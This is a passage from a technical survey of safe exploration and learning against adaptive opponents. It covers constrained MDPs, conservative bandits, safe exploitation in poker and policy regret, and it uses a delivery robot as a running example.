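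Pandit and colleagues tested this on a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building. The positive total was 6 to 9 times lower than with two types of method that carry past costs forward, and the loss of reward was lower or comparable. This is the most direct evidence that an agent can switch between ready-made controllers within a limit without using good episodes to offset bad ones. In the basic version, the limit still applies to an average over conditions, so the supervisor may exceed it on windy days and make up for that on calm ones. A second version has to meet the limit in every condition, and they prove the same rates for it.

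An agent that has to learn everything by trial can't avoid violations, but a known safe policy allows a stronger guarantee. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) mixes a safe baseline policy with each new candidate during its search. As long as its statistical estimates hold, every randomised policy it uses meets the limit. The robot could test "always cross" by choosing it at random for five shifts in twelve, on average, and never crossing in the others. The average risk would then be exactly 0.2%, but the risk on any shift that uses "always cross" would still be 0.48%.

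### Why mixing fails under a per-step limit

Ganguly and Ghosh (2025), in *Provably Efficient Sample Complexity for Robust Constrained MDP*, explain why randomising helps under an average limit but not under a strict per-step limit. Their agent must collect a minimum total of some benefit, even if the real environment behaves worse than the simulator. Under the per-step limit, the agent must guarantee that minimum from every situation it reaches, whatever the environment does within the permitted range.

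An agent might mix an unsafe action with a safe one so that the average risk looks acceptable before the draw. If the draw selects the unsafe action, the agent can end up in a situation where it can no longer guarantee that total risk stays within the limit. Every action that could be selected must therefore be safe, and randomising among safe actions does not increase the reward.

Under an average limit, the agent can offset bad outcomes of the random draw with good ones. In one of Ganguly and Ghosh's examples, the agent earns 0 under the per-step rule and 1/2 under the average rule. Such a gap can arise even from a single choice. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and no benefit, another gives a benefit of 1 and no reward, and the required benefit is 1/2. An agent that must meet the requirement every time always takes the second action and earns nothing, while an agent that must meet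 it only on average can choose between the actions with a fair coin and earn 1/2 on average.

The effect of a step limit therefore depends on whether it applies before or after the robot draws its action. Before the draw at a busy road, the robot's risk is 30% of 2%, or 0.6%, which is under the 1% limit. If the limit applied then, the robot could cross in half of all busy rounds and comply every time, with an average risk of 0.28%. If the limit applies to the action drawn, the robot must wait at every busy road.

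## Depart from the safe policy only when earlier gains cover the loss

An average-cost limit lets the task policy incur some cost from the first round, before anyone knows how well it performs. A more cautious operator can make the fallback policy the default and let the task policy act only when gains from earlier rounds would cover a bad result. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) motivates this rule with an invented company, Zonlex, whose engineers have refined its web page over many years. The manager suspects that a different page would bring in more money, but testing this means showing visitors pages that may do worse. Zonlex needs cash to operate, so it can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point.

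The setting is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several options (arms) and sees only that option's reward. The choice doesn't affect which options are available later.

### A floor under total reward

Let *r*ₛ be the reward in round *s*, *r*₀ the fallback's average reward per round, and *α* the fraction that the operator is willing to lose. The rule is

*r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₜ ≥ (1 − *α*) × *r*₀ × *t*, for every *t*

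The *budget* is the left-hand side minus the right-hand side, and it must never be negative.

The delivery robot earns 4 points a round by waiting. Suppose it moves to a new route where nobody knows how many points crossing will earn, and the operator sets the floor at 90% of the fallback's reward, or 3.6 points a round.

| What the robot has done | Total earned | Floor | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
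| Waited for 50 rounds | 200 | 180 | 20 |
| Then made five trials that earned nothing | 200 | 198 | 2 |
| Then made a sixth that earned nothing | 200 | 201.6 | −1.6 |

The robot's budget covers five such trials but not a sixth. Each round of waiting adds 0.4 points to the budget and each failed trial removes 3.6, so nine rounds of waiting make up for one failure. A crossing that earns 10 points adds 6.4. If crossing works on the new route, the robot soon has enough budget to cross at any time. If crossing never earns anything, the robot wastes at most one round in ten.

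### Conservative UCB

Wu and colleagues build their algorithm on UCB (upper confidence bound), a standard method that gives each option the benefit of the doubt. In each round, the algorithm works as follows:

1. It calculates a confidence interval for each option's average reward. The interval narrows as the agent tries the option more often.
2. It selects the option whose interval has the highest upper end, as ordinary UCB does.
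3. It calculates what the budget would be after playing that option, valuing each alternative to the fallback at the lower end of its interval.
4. If the result isn't negative, the agent plays the selected option. Otherwise it plays the fallback.

An untested option counts as zero in step 3, so the robot must wait nine rounds before its first crossing. One crossing that earns 10 points hardly changes the calculation, because the interval is still wide after a single trial. The floor holds in every round as long as all the intervals are correct, and the designer chooses the probability that they are.

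The usual measure of what learning costs is regret, the shortfall against always playing the best option. With *K* alternatives and *n* rounds, ordinary UCB has a regret of order √(*nKL*), where *L* is a factor that grows only logarithmically with *n*. The floor adds a term of order

*KL*/(*αr*₀)

when average rewards lie between 0 and 1. If the robot's 10 points count as 1, then *r*₀ is 0.4, and with *α* = 0.1 the factor 1/(*αr*₀) is 25. Because this term barely grows with *n*, it matters less and less over a long run.

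A simpler plan is to build the whole reserve first and then learn freely. In Wu and colleagues' analysis, this multiplies the regret by about 1/(*αr*₀) instead of adding a term to it. The robot's reserve grows by 0.4 points per round of waiting, so to cover a possible loss of 1,000 points, the robot would have to wait 2,500 rounds, or 25 shifts, before its first trial.

Wu and colleagues also prove that, in the worst case, any algorithm has regret of at least order *K*/(*αr*₀), even if the floor applies only in the last round. Requiring the floor throughout therefore makes little difference to the worst case, but it can matter in practice. In their simulations, the fallback earned 0.5 on average, one other option earned 0.6 and three earned 0.4. An algorithm that had to meet the floor only at the end had low regret but fell below the floor early on. Conservative UCB stayed at or above it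 and eventually did nearly as well as ordinary UCB.

If the alternatives' rewards don't follow fixed probabilities, the proven bound on the extra loss is larger, of order *KL*²/(*αr*₀)². The robot's factor of 25 becomes 625, and Wu and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could avoid this increase. This analysis still takes each round's rewards as given. Unlike policy regret, it doesn't count how the robot's earlier choices may have changed them.

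*Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) applies the same kind of floor when the fallback is the company's existing strategy and its action can change from round to round, for instance depending on who is visiting the website.

### When a bad trial weakens the fallback

In a bandit, a round of the fallback always adds to the budget. Garcelon, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this may not hold when actions change the state. Suppose a trial on a steep new route drains the robot's battery, and that with a low battery the fallback earns only 1 point a round. The floor still rises by 3.6 points a round, because a robot that had never tried the route would have a charged battery. Each fallback round now reduces the budget by 2.6 points. Before a trial, the agent must therefore check that the budget covers both the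 loss during the trial and any later losses from the state the trial may leave it in.

Garcelon and colleagues compare the expected total reward of the policies chosen so far with the expected total of following the fallback from the start. They reject comparing the rewards actually received, because even the best policy can fall below the floor through bad luck, and a margin for luck would have to grow in proportion to √*t*. Comparing the policies' long-run averages doesn't work well either, because a policy may earn much less than its average while the system is still recovering from the previous policy.

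The CUCRL2 algorithm keeps one policy for a stretch of steps before choosing again. It estimates the rewards and transition probabilities, with a confidence range for each, and finds the policy that would do best if the true values were as favourable as those ranges allow. It then checks whether the floor would still hold under unfavourable values, after subtracting an allowance for the reward that may be lost with each change of policy. If the candidate fails the check, the fallback acts for that stretch.

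Over *T* steps, the regret is of order √*T*, the same rate as without a floor. The number of steps the fallback needs to take can also grow as √*T*, whereas in a bandit it stays almost constant. For tasks that restart from the same state after a fixed number of steps, the number of fallback episodes grows only logarithmically. Each restart recharges the robot's battery, so each fallback episode earns its full reward.

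Garcelon and colleagues tested CUCRL2 on a simulated stockroom that holds up to six items, where a manager decides each month how many to order. The fallback was a simple ordering rule that earned about 94% of the best possible long-run reward. Over the first 15,000 steps, CUCRL2 never fell below the floor, while the ordinary algorithm often did, especially when the floor was strict. However, CUCRL2 took longer to learn the best policy. The tested version also re-estimated its earlier policies as new data arrived. This gives a better estimate of the budget, but the regret proof doesn't cover it.

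### Limits that hold in every episode

A floor under expected reward still allows single episodes to go badly. Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, set a limit that must hold in every round of every episode, whatever random events occur. Their agent maximises reward but has to keep a separate cost close to what the fallback would have incurred. If *J*ₜ is the agent's total cost up to round *t* and *J*ₜ† is the fallback's under the same random events, the requirement is

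*J*ₜ ≤ (1 + *λ*) *J*ₜ† + *bt*

The operator chooses *λ* and *b*. With *λ* = 0.1 and *b* = 0.2, if the fallback would have had a total loss of 100 by round 50, the agent's total loss may reach 1.1 × 100 + 0.2 × 50 = 120.

One application is cooling in data centres. Operators have long trusted rule-based controllers to keep the temperature in a safe range, though these controllers may waste energy. A learning controller could save some of that energy, but it is most likely to overheat the equipment early, while it is still exploring. Yang and colleagues therefore want the limit to hold from the first episode.

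The agent can't observe *J*ₜ†, because the fallback isn't in control. Yang and colleagues get round this with assumptions about how the system behaves:

- Costs and next states change only gradually as the state and action change, and the agent knows the maximum rate.
- If the fallback starts from two nearby states, the distance between the two resulting paths stays within a known bound.

A small departure from the fallback's action can then raise present and future costs only by an amount the agent can calculate. In each round, the agent works out how far it may depart. If the task policy's action falls outside that range, the agent moves it to the edge of the range. Low costs in earlier rounds allow larger departures later, so the agent still builds a reserve, but it can use the reserve for slight adjustments instead of whole trials.

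Yang and colleagues prove that the agent's reward approaches the best that this scheme allows. They acknowledge that nobody can guarantee such limits without some prior knowledge of the system. Their assumptions suit temperatures, which change gradually, better than collisions. A few centimetres of steering can decide whether a robot hits a bollard, so a tiny change in the action can make the cost jump.

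### Staking what an opponent has given away

The same accounting works in a zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss. The *minimax value* is the highest average payoff a player can guarantee whatever the opponent does. In rock-paper-scissors, if the loser of each round gives the winner one point, this value is 0, and a player guarantees it by choosing each move with probability one third. This strategy is a natural fallback, but it earns nothing extra from an opponent who plays rock too often. Playing paper every time would earn more until the opponent noticed and switched to scissors.

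*Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) showed that a player can sometimes exploit an opponent's mistakes and still guarantee the minimax value. The player risks only *gifts*, which are what the player has already gained, on average, from the opponent's mistakes. Ganzfried and Sandholm had earlier conjectured that such safe exploitation was impossible, according to *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023).

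Suppose the opponent has a fourth move, "fumble", which loses 3 points against anything. One fumble puts 3 points in the budget. Playing paper for certain risks 1 point a round, so the player can do it for three rounds. If the opponent answers with scissors every time, the budget returns to zero and the player goes back to the random strategy, having lost only the 3 points gained from the fumble. An opponent who fumbled to set a trap would at best break even.

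A lucky win doesn't count as a gift. If a player throws at random and happens to beat rock with paper, the expected payoff against rock was still 0, so the budget doesn't change. In ordinary rock-paper-scissors, every move does equally well against the random strategy, so the opponent can't make a gift while the player uses it, and the player never builds a budget. Safe exploitation therefore requires a game in which some mistakes lower the opponent's expected payoff even against the fallback.

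In poker, the player can't see the opponent's whole strategy. To avoid overestimating the gains from the opponent's mistakes, the algorithm Jeary and Turrini describe assumes that the opponent's strategy was the best one consistent with the observed actions and cards. Some versions wait until these gains cover the full risk of the most profitable response to their model of the opponent. Others risk whatever they have gained so far.

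Ganzfried and Sandholm tested their methods on Kuhn poker, a two-player game with a three-card deck. The methods that risked gifts aggressively did significantly better than one that always chose the most profitable equilibrium strategy. Against strong opponents that changed their play during the match, all the safe methods did significantly better than an unsafe best response.

These algorithms need an exact equilibrium strategy, which nobody can compute for the largest forms of poker. The two-player no-limit game has about 10¹⁶¹ decision points. Jeary and Turrini therefore replace the minimax value with the worst result that the player's own approximate strategy could suffer. This makes the method practical but lowers the minimum result it guarantees. If the fallback could lose 0.05 points a hand at worst and the opponent wins only 0.02 a hand from it, the player's budget for taking risks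 grows by 0.03 a hand, even though the player is losing 0.02 a hand.

A player can depart from the fallback without earlier gains. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) lets every strategy, including those used only to gather information, have a guaranteed value slightly below the fallback's. This allowance is the same for every strategy and doesn't depend on what the opponent has given away. With an allowance of 0.01 points a hand, the player could fall 10 points below the fallback's guarantee over 1,000 hands.

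### Rules that watch the other players

In games with more than two players, or where the players' interests partly coincide, the minimax value may be so low that guaranteeing it is of little use. An agent can instead watch how the others behave and retreat to an equilibrium strategy when their behavior changes. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm's 2003 algorithm AWESOME ("Adapt When Everybody is Stationary, Otherwise Move to Equilibrium") does this. An equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by departing alone.

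The agent calculates an equilibrium in advance and starts by playing its part in it. It continues as long as the others' moves are consistent with their parts. If they aren't, but the others seem to have settled on other fixed strategies, the agent learns the best response to those. When the evidence rules out fixed strategies too, the agent returns to the equilibrium and starts again. It makes each test stricter than the last and collects more data for it, so that chance variation doesn't keep causing restarts.

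Conitzer and Sandholm proved that AWESOME learns a best response to opponents with fixed strategies, and that the players settle on an equilibrium if they all use it. Neither result limits what the agent can lose to an opponent that keeps changing its strategy. *BL-WoLF*, also by Conitzer and Sandholm, addresses that problem for zero-sum games. The opponent knows the game and the learner's strategy, while the learner knows only which family the game belongs to. The learner is judged by how much it loses while learning rather than how many rounds it takes, so a slow learner does well if it loses little.

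Abbadi, Laraki and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *Constant Regret in General Games via Higher-Order Optimism*, use a single permanent switch. Their learning algorithm, HOOD, has an unusual property. If all *N* players use it and each has at most *K* moves, no player's regret ever exceeds

45(*N* + 1)³ × (16 + 4 log *K* + log² *K*)

however long they play. Payoffs lie between −1 and 1, and regret is the shortfall against the best single move, given what the others actually played.

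A player whose regret exceeds this limit can therefore be certain that somebody isn't following the algorithm. The player then switches permanently to a method such as Hedge, which performs well against any sequence of payoffs, and the player's average regret falls to zero or below in the long run. If everyone follows the rule, nobody ever switches, because all the players use HOOD until the first switch and, by the theorem, no one's regret can pass the limit while they all use it.

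The trigger has no false alarms because each player sees exactly what every move would have earned it on average against the others' current strategies. If that information were noisy, an unlucky run could look like a departure from the rule. The trigger is also slow. For two players with three moves each, the regret limit is about 26,000 points, and regret can rise by at most 2 points a round, so a player facing a hostile opponent would stay with HOOD for at least 13,000 rounds. Once one player has switched, the theorem's guarantee no longer covers the others, who may then switch too.

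Several learners may also need to protect themselves together. In an example from *Non-manipulability and Approachability Beyond Two-Player Games* (Collina, Fullerton and colleagues, 2026), sellers on an online marketplace use pricing algorithms that the marketplace's owner might manipulate. If all the sellers use the paper's algorithms, the owner gains almost nothing in the long run by varying its strategy instead of keeping to a fixed one. One version also checks the payoffs for signs of defection. If another seller abandons the plan, this version still limits each seller's own regret, but it no longer guarantees that the owner can't manipulate the group.

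### Losses that reward can't repair

The conservative rule protects total reward, which may not account for accidents. Under the robot's original scoring, crossing a busy road earns 10 points and adds 6.4 to the budget, despite a 2% risk of an accident. If the only constraint is a minimum number of points, the robot could keep crossing in front of traffic without violating it.

The operator could include accidents in the score, for example by deducting 500 points for each one. A busy crossing then earns 10 − 0.02 × 500 = 0 points on average. After 50 rounds of waiting, the budget covers five busy crossings, as in the table. But the chance of at least one accident in the five is 9.6%, and one accident would lose 500 points, against a budget of 20. The rule still allows these crossings because it compares expected totals.

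*A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the floor to the rewards actually received and assumes that the fallback's reward is known and constant. This is far stricter for the robot, which would have to wait 1,234 rounds, or more than twelve shifts, to be sure of staying above the floor even if its first crossing ends in an accident.

The paper recommends this version for tasks such as health care and investment. The recommendation is more convincing for investment, because earlier profits can offset later losses, while good results with some patients can't make up for harm to another.

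Rare accidents are also hard to learn about from rewards. The robot has about a two-in-three chance of making twenty busy crossings without an accident, and its recorded average would then be 10 points, which is too high. Confidence intervals that allowed for 500-point losses would guard against this overestimate, but they would still be tens of points wide after thousands of crossings.

Garcelon and colleagues' guarantee doesn't cover irreversible losses, because it assumes that the agent can eventually get from any state to any other, whichever policy it follows. The regret bound grows with the longest expected time this could take. A robot with a flat battery can return to work after a delay, but a wrecked robot never can, so that time is infinite and the bound places no limit on regret.

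The rule suits revenue, stock, energy use and poker chips, where later gains can replace what a trial loses and the same party receives the gains and bears the losses. If a trial could also injure someone, the operator needs a separate limit on that risk, however large the budget of earlier gains.

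## Plan for an environment that reacts to switching

The conservative rule credits each policy with the rewards it earned while it was in control. That works for a web page, because tomorrow's visitors don't know what today's visitors saw. When other people respond to an agent's switches, some of a policy's effects arrive later, often after another policy has taken over, and the rule then credits the wrong policy.

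The standard example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players simultaneously choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. Suppose the opponent plays tit-for-tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the other player's previous move.

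In any single round, defecting earns more than cooperating. It earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. A learner that judges each round alone therefore comes to defect every time. Tit-for-tat responds by defecting too, so over 100 rounds the learner earns 5 + 99 × 1 = 104 points. Always cooperating would have earned 300, because tit-for-tat would have kept cooperating. The learner can't detect this mistake from its own records, because no fixed choice would have earned more against the moves the opponent actually made.

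### Following each strategy for longer and longer runs

One remedy comes from de Farias and Megiddo, in *How to Combine Expert (or Novice) Advice when Actions Impact the Environment*. Their Strategic Experts Algorithm keeps each strategy in control long enough to find out how the opponent reacts to it. For every strategy on its list, the algorithm records the number of runs so far, *N*, and the average reward, *M*. Both start at zero. Run number *i* works as follows:

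1. With probability 1/*i*, the algorithm explores by picking a strategy at random. Otherwise it picks the strategy with the highest *M*.
2. It adds 1 to that strategy's *N* and follows the strategy for *N* rounds. A strategy's first run therefore lasts one round, its second lasts two, and so on.
3. It calculates the average reward *R* over the run and changes *M* to *M* + (2/(*N* + 1)) × (*R* − *M*).

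The factor 2/(*N* + 1) gives every round equal weight, because the strategy's latest run accounts for *N* of its *N*(*N* + 1)/2 rounds so far.

One-round trials against tit-for-tat wrongly rank defection above cooperation, because a single defection just after cooperating earns 5 and a single cooperative move just after defecting earns 0. Over a run of *n* rounds, defection averages at most 1 + 4/*n* and cooperation at least 3 − 3/*n*. Cooperation therefore has the higher average in runs of four or more rounds. Over ten rounds, it averages at least 2.7, while defection averages at most 1.4.

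De Farias and Megiddo prove two guarantees. One, which needs no assumptions about the opponent, is that in the long run the algorithm's average reward is at least as high as the average any strategy earned while the algorithm was using it. This guarantee is limited because a good strategy may have earned less after earlier strategies provoked the opponent.

The stronger guarantee requires the opponent to be *flexible*. Each strategy must have a long-run average reward, *μ*, that doesn't depend on earlier play. If the player follows the strategy for *s* rounds from any point in the game, the expected gap between the average reward over those rounds and *μ* must be at most *c*/*s*^*τ*, for some constant *c* and some *τ* above 1/4. The algorithm's long-run average is then at least the highest *μ* of any strategy on the list. Tit-for-tat is flexible towards a player who always cooperates or always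 defects, because it responds only to the player's previous move.

This guarantee holds in the limit, which can take many rounds to approach. Suppose the algorithm has only these two strategies and defects first. It then needs three exploratory runs of cooperation before cooperation has the better record. The first run earns 0, the second earns 0 and 3, and the third earns 0, 3 and 3, for an average of 1.5 over the six rounds. Because the algorithm explores less often over time, the expected number of these exploratory runs reaches three only after about 600 runs in total, or roughly 190,000 rounds.

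*Exploration-Exploitation Tradeoffs for Experts Algorithms in Reactive Environments*, a follow-up by de Farias and Megiddo, analyses faster schedules. If the algorithm explores with probability 1/√*i* instead of 1/*i*, the same calculation gives 18 runs and about 130 rounds. The algorithm can also do all its exploring at the start, but then it will never detect later changes in the opponent. Exploring at a constant rate lets it detect them but permanently lowers its reward. Runs of a fixed length give results sooner, but they can miss a reaction that takes longer than one run to appear.

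Poland and Hutter (2005), in *Universal Learning of Repeated Matrix Games*, tested a related algorithm with lengthening runs in simulated games of 20,000 rounds. It learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat and with a harder opponent that cooperates only after three cooperative moves in a row. A planner that modelled the opponent and looked up to eight moves ahead learned to cooperate with tit-for-tat much sooner. It didn't learn to cooperate with the harder opponent, because it never calculated that three trial moves would be worth the lost reward. Two copies of the lengthening-run algorithm usually ended up defecting against each other. The delivery robot may face a similar problem, since the drivers at its crossing are learning too.

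### Policy regret

Policy regret measures the loss that the defecting learner's records missed. Let *r*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be the reward in round *t* after the actions *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, so that the whole history can matter, and let *X*₁, *X*₂, … be the actions the agent actually took. The usual measure is

regret = max over *y* of E[Σ *r*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ₋₁, *y*) − Σ *r*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ)]

In 2012, Arora and colleagues proposed to replace it with

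policy regret = max over *y* of Σ *r*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*) − E[Σ *r*ₜ(*X*₁, …, *X*ₜ)]

The usual measure of regret compares the agent's score with what it would have scored by playing *y* in every round while the opponent still reacted to the agent's real moves. Arora and colleagues object that nobody could be in that position. Policy regret instead assumes that the opponent would have reacted to *y* from the start. If an agent defects for 100 rounds against tit-for-tat, its usual regret is 0, but its policy regret is 196, because it scored 104 and would have scored 300 by always cooperating.

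The delivery robot can make the same mistake. Suppose drivers have learned that it always gives way, so half of all rounds are busy, and the robot averages 7 points a round by waiting whenever the road is busy. A second policy also never crosses a busy road, but it signals early and moves up to the kerb, which loses 0.5 points a round in time and battery use. If the robot tries this policy for single rounds, drivers don't have time to notice, and it averages 6.5 points. If the robot kept it up for months, drivers might start slowing down again. If the share of busy rounds then fell back to 20%, the policy would average 8.3 points. Judged against recorded traffic, the robot is right to keep waiting without signalling, but its policy regret would then be 1.3 points a round.

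An agent can lower its usual regret by making its situation worse. If some habit of the robot's led drivers to block the crossing, every alternative would score as badly as the habit, and regret would stop growing. In 2018, Arora and colleagues gave a game in which the two measures conflict. Repeating an action earns 1/2 a round. Changing to another action after two identical moves earns 1, but the round after any change earns nothing. The best plan is never to change, yet its usual regret grows by 1/2 every round, because a change that the game did not react to would have earned 1 each time. Only players who earn almost nothing have low regret by the usual measure.

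The same paper shows that the conflict disappears when both players use low-regret algorithms that are *stable*, meaning the last few moves hardly affect what they do next. Low regret then implies low policy regret, but not a good outcome. Two such learners in the prisoner's dilemma end up defecting, and neither has much policy regret, because the other would barely respond to a few rounds of cooperation.

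### Opponents that never forget

An agent learns successfully if its policy regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds *T* (is *sublinear*), since its shortfall per round then shrinks towards zero. No algorithm can guarantee this against every opponent. The proof by Arora and colleagues (2012) uses an opponent that responds only to the agent's first move. The opponent picks an action *y* that the algorithm plays first with probability *p* > 0. If the agent starts with *y*, it gets the worst possible reward in every later round, whatever it does. If it starts with any other action, it gets the best possible reward in every later round. The agent's expected loss is about *pT*, while a player who always chose another action would lose nothing. With two actions, the algorithm must play one of them first with probability at least 1/2, so the opponent can make the agent lose at least half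 of the available reward in expectation. The agent's usual regret is still zero, because all actions earn the same after the first round.

Learning becomes possible if the opponent's response depends only on the agent's current action and the previous *m* actions. The agent plays in blocks of *B* rounds, where *B* is greater than *m*. In each block it repeats one action chosen by any ordinary learning algorithm, then gives the algorithm the average reward over the block as though the block had been one round. After the first *m* rounds of a block, the opponent's response depends only on the repeated action, so the agent sees the response that this action would bring if it were permanent.

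If the ordinary algorithm's regret over *J* rounds is at most *R*(*J*), the policy regret over *T* rounds is at most

*B* × *R*(*T*/*B*) + *Tm*/*B* + *B*

The first term is the regret from learning with fewer, longer trials. The second allows for the start of each block, when the opponent is still reacting to the previous action. The third covers an unfinished block at the end. For a typical bandit algorithm, *R*(*J*) grows as √*J*, so the first term grows as √(*TB*). The table shows the bound for a million rounds and a memory of one round, ignoring constants.

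| Block length | Cost of slower learning | Cost of the opponent's memory | Total bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 3,162 | 100,000 | about 103,000 |
| 100 rounds | 10,000 | 10,000 | about 20,000 |
| 1,000 rounds | 31,623 | 1,000 | about 34,000 |

The two main sources of regret balance when *B* is about *T*^(1/3), which makes each about *T*^(2/3). Against an opponent without memory, the same algorithm would have a regret of about √*T*, which is 1,000 here. The agent doesn't need to know *m*, but knowing it helps because the agent can then leave the first *m* rounds of each block out of the average.

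### Why switching costs lead to the two-thirds power

Arora and colleagues didn't know whether any algorithm could do better than *T*^(2/3). Dekel, Ding and colleagues (2013), in *Bandits with Switching Costs*, proved that none can, apart from logarithmic factors. They studied the simplest opponent with a memory, which adds 1 to the agent's loss each time the agent changes its action. Their examples of switching costs include the expense of reconfiguring a production line and the annoyance of a website that keeps changing.

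In the proof, an agent can learn which action is better only by switching. The basic construction comes from *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries* (2013). The losses of two actions follow the same random walk, but one is always slightly lower. An agent that stays with one action sees only the random walk, so it can't tell whether a good hour came from the action or from the conditions that hour. Switching lets it compare the losses just before and just after.

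Suppose there are a million rounds and the worse action loses 0.01 more per round than the better one. An agent that always takes the worse action loses an extra 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,000. To detect the gap despite the noise, it needs roughly 1/0.01² = 10,000 switches, which also add 10,000 to its loss at 1 per switch. Either way, the extra loss is about *T*^(2/3), where *T* is the number of rounds.

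An ordinary random walk would drift outside the permitted range of losses, and the earlier proof had to allow this. Dekel and colleagues built a walk in which each round adds noise to the value of an earlier round, chosen by a rule based on the binary digits of the round number. In every second round, the rule picks a round further back than the one just before. Over a million rounds, no value is the sum of more than 20 random steps, so the losses stay in range, and each switch still reveals very little. Dekel and colleagues also show that any bandit algorithm that achieves √*T* regret when switching carries no penalty can be forced to switch in a large share of rounds. An operator therefore can't rely on such an algorithm to switch rarely.

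The difficulty depends on what the agent can see. If it learns after each round what every action would have earned, its regret with switching costs is only about √*T*. *Understanding the Role of Feedback in Online Learning with Switching Costs* (2023) considers agents with a limited budget of observations. When the budget is large, agents that see only the reward of the action they took can't reach the best rate, though they could without switching costs. The delivery robot gets some information about actions it didn't take, since while it waits its cameras can record whether a gap in the traffic was long enough to cross. But they can't record how drivers would have behaved towards a robot with a different reputation. The 2013 paper that introduced the random-walk construction shows that this limit matters, because if losses may drift, opponents with a bounded memory can force a regret of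 *T*^(2/3) even on an agent that sees every action's loss.

Policies with internal memory cause a separate problem. Feige, Koren and Tennenholtz (2014), in *Chasing Ghosts*, describe a commuter whose policy picks tomorrow's route according to how well today's went. After a few days on other routes, the commuter can't tell which route the policy would have reached by now, and so can't simply resume the policy from there. Even if traffic doesn't react to the commuter's choices, no algorithm can guarantee regret below about *T*/(log *T*)^(3/2) over *T* rounds. For a million rounds that is about 20,000, ignoring constants. A system that hands control back to a task policy with internal memory needs a rule for what that memory should contain after the interruption.

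### Results from 2026

*T*^(2/3) is the best possible rate against the hardest opponents with bounded memory, but more regular opponents allow a better one. In *Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games*, the agent sees only part of the state, and the opponent's response is a fixed function of the agent's last *m* policies. The agent keeps a set of models of the world and of the opponent, all consistent with the data so far. It works in epochs:

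1. It picks the policy that would earn most under the most favourable model in the set.
2. It follows that policy for *m* − 1 warm-up episodes and discards the data, because the opponent is still reacting to earlier policies.
3. It continues with the same policy and records the results, for up to 2 episodes in the first epoch, 4 in the second, 8 in the third and so on.
4. It ends the epoch early if the results contradict the model that made the policy look good.

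Policy regret then grows only as about √*T*. The doubling schedule produces at most about 21 policies in a million episodes, and early endings add more. The early endings are essential because without them, one mistaken model could keep the agent on a bad policy for a large share of the run.

The improvement over *T*^(2/3) probably comes from the fixed rules in the 2026 model. Neither the world nor the opponent's way of reacting changes over time, so old data remain useful. In the proof by Dekel and colleagues, conditions drift, so the agent can't compare an early result with a much later one. They point out that if the noise were independent from round to round, an agent choosing among *k* actions could find the best with at most *k* − 1 switches.

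The theorem also assumes that the correct model is in the agent's set, that a few steps of observations reveal enough about the hidden state, and that small changes in the agent's policy cause only small changes in the opponent's response. An extension covers opponents whose memory fades steadily instead of ending after *m* episodes. Neither version covers a driver who ignores the robot for months and then, after one near miss, avoids that street for good.

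Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, question the standard used in the policy regret bounds for blocks, which compare the agent with a player who repeats one action for ever. They instead compare it with strategies that can respond to the opponent's past moves and change over time. When two tit-for-tat players meet, each earns 3 points a round. The usual measure gives each a regret of 2 points a round, because defecting against the other's recorded cooperation would have earned 5. Under the new measure, their regret is sublinear, as it should be for a strategy that keeps cooperation going.

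This stricter standard is harder to meet. Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, regret must grow in proportion to *T* unless both sides have limited memory and the comparison strategy varies by a limited amount. Even within those limits, the optimisation problem is non-convex, so an algorithm that improves its strategy in small steps can get stuck. One of their three algorithms assumes a solver for such problems, another minimises a simpler approximation, and the third requires opponents to change their strategies slowly. In experiments on games such as the stag hunt, in which two hunters do best together but each is safer alone, minimising the new measures led to more cooperation and higher rewards.

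### Testing a policy without giving the result away

Trials can also teach the opponent to avoid mistakes. Lyu and Xu (2026), in *Sequential Selection against an Adaptive Opponent*, study a player who tests strategies in practice games and then chooses one for the next game. Their example is a game played with a pile of stones. Each player in turn must remove either one stone or two, and the winner is the player who empties the pile. A strategy works by leading the opponent to a position where it tends to make a mistake. Each time the opponent reaches that position, it becomes less likely to make the mistake.

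Suppose the opponent errs 80% of the time at first, and each game multiplies that probability by 0.95. After ten games the player has won 6.4 on average, but the chance of winning the eleventh is only 48%. Policy regret doesn't capture this decline because it adds up the games already played. An operator deciding whether to return control to a task policy needs to know how that policy will do next.

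Lyu and Xu prove that the player must keep the end of the test secret. If the decision to stop depends only on the record that both sides can see, the opponent can work out when testing will end and correct its weakness just before the game that counts. No such rule can both avoid bad choices and reliably find good ones. Their procedure therefore draws a secret number between 0 and 1 before testing, adds up evidence that the strategy beats its target, and selects the strategy once the total reaches that number.

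The number of practice games needed is inversely proportional to the tolerated chance of choosing a strategy that no longer works. Reducing that chance from 4% to 1% takes four times as many games, and the strategy's advantage has to last through all of them. If the player knew the opponent would never adapt, the number would grow only with the logarithm of 1 divided by the tolerated chance. The guarantee also assumes that once the opponent has corrected a weakness, the weakness doesn't return while the player keeps using the same strategy.

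### Committing to a random strategy

Chance can also influence what other people decide to do. Suppose a pedestrian knows that the delivery robot always stops. Stepping out in front of it saves a little time, worth 1 to the pedestrian. If the robot kept moving, the pedestrian would lose 19. If the robot moves on with probability *p*, the pedestrian's expected gain from stepping out is

(1 − *p*) × 1 − *p* × 19 = 1 − 20*p*

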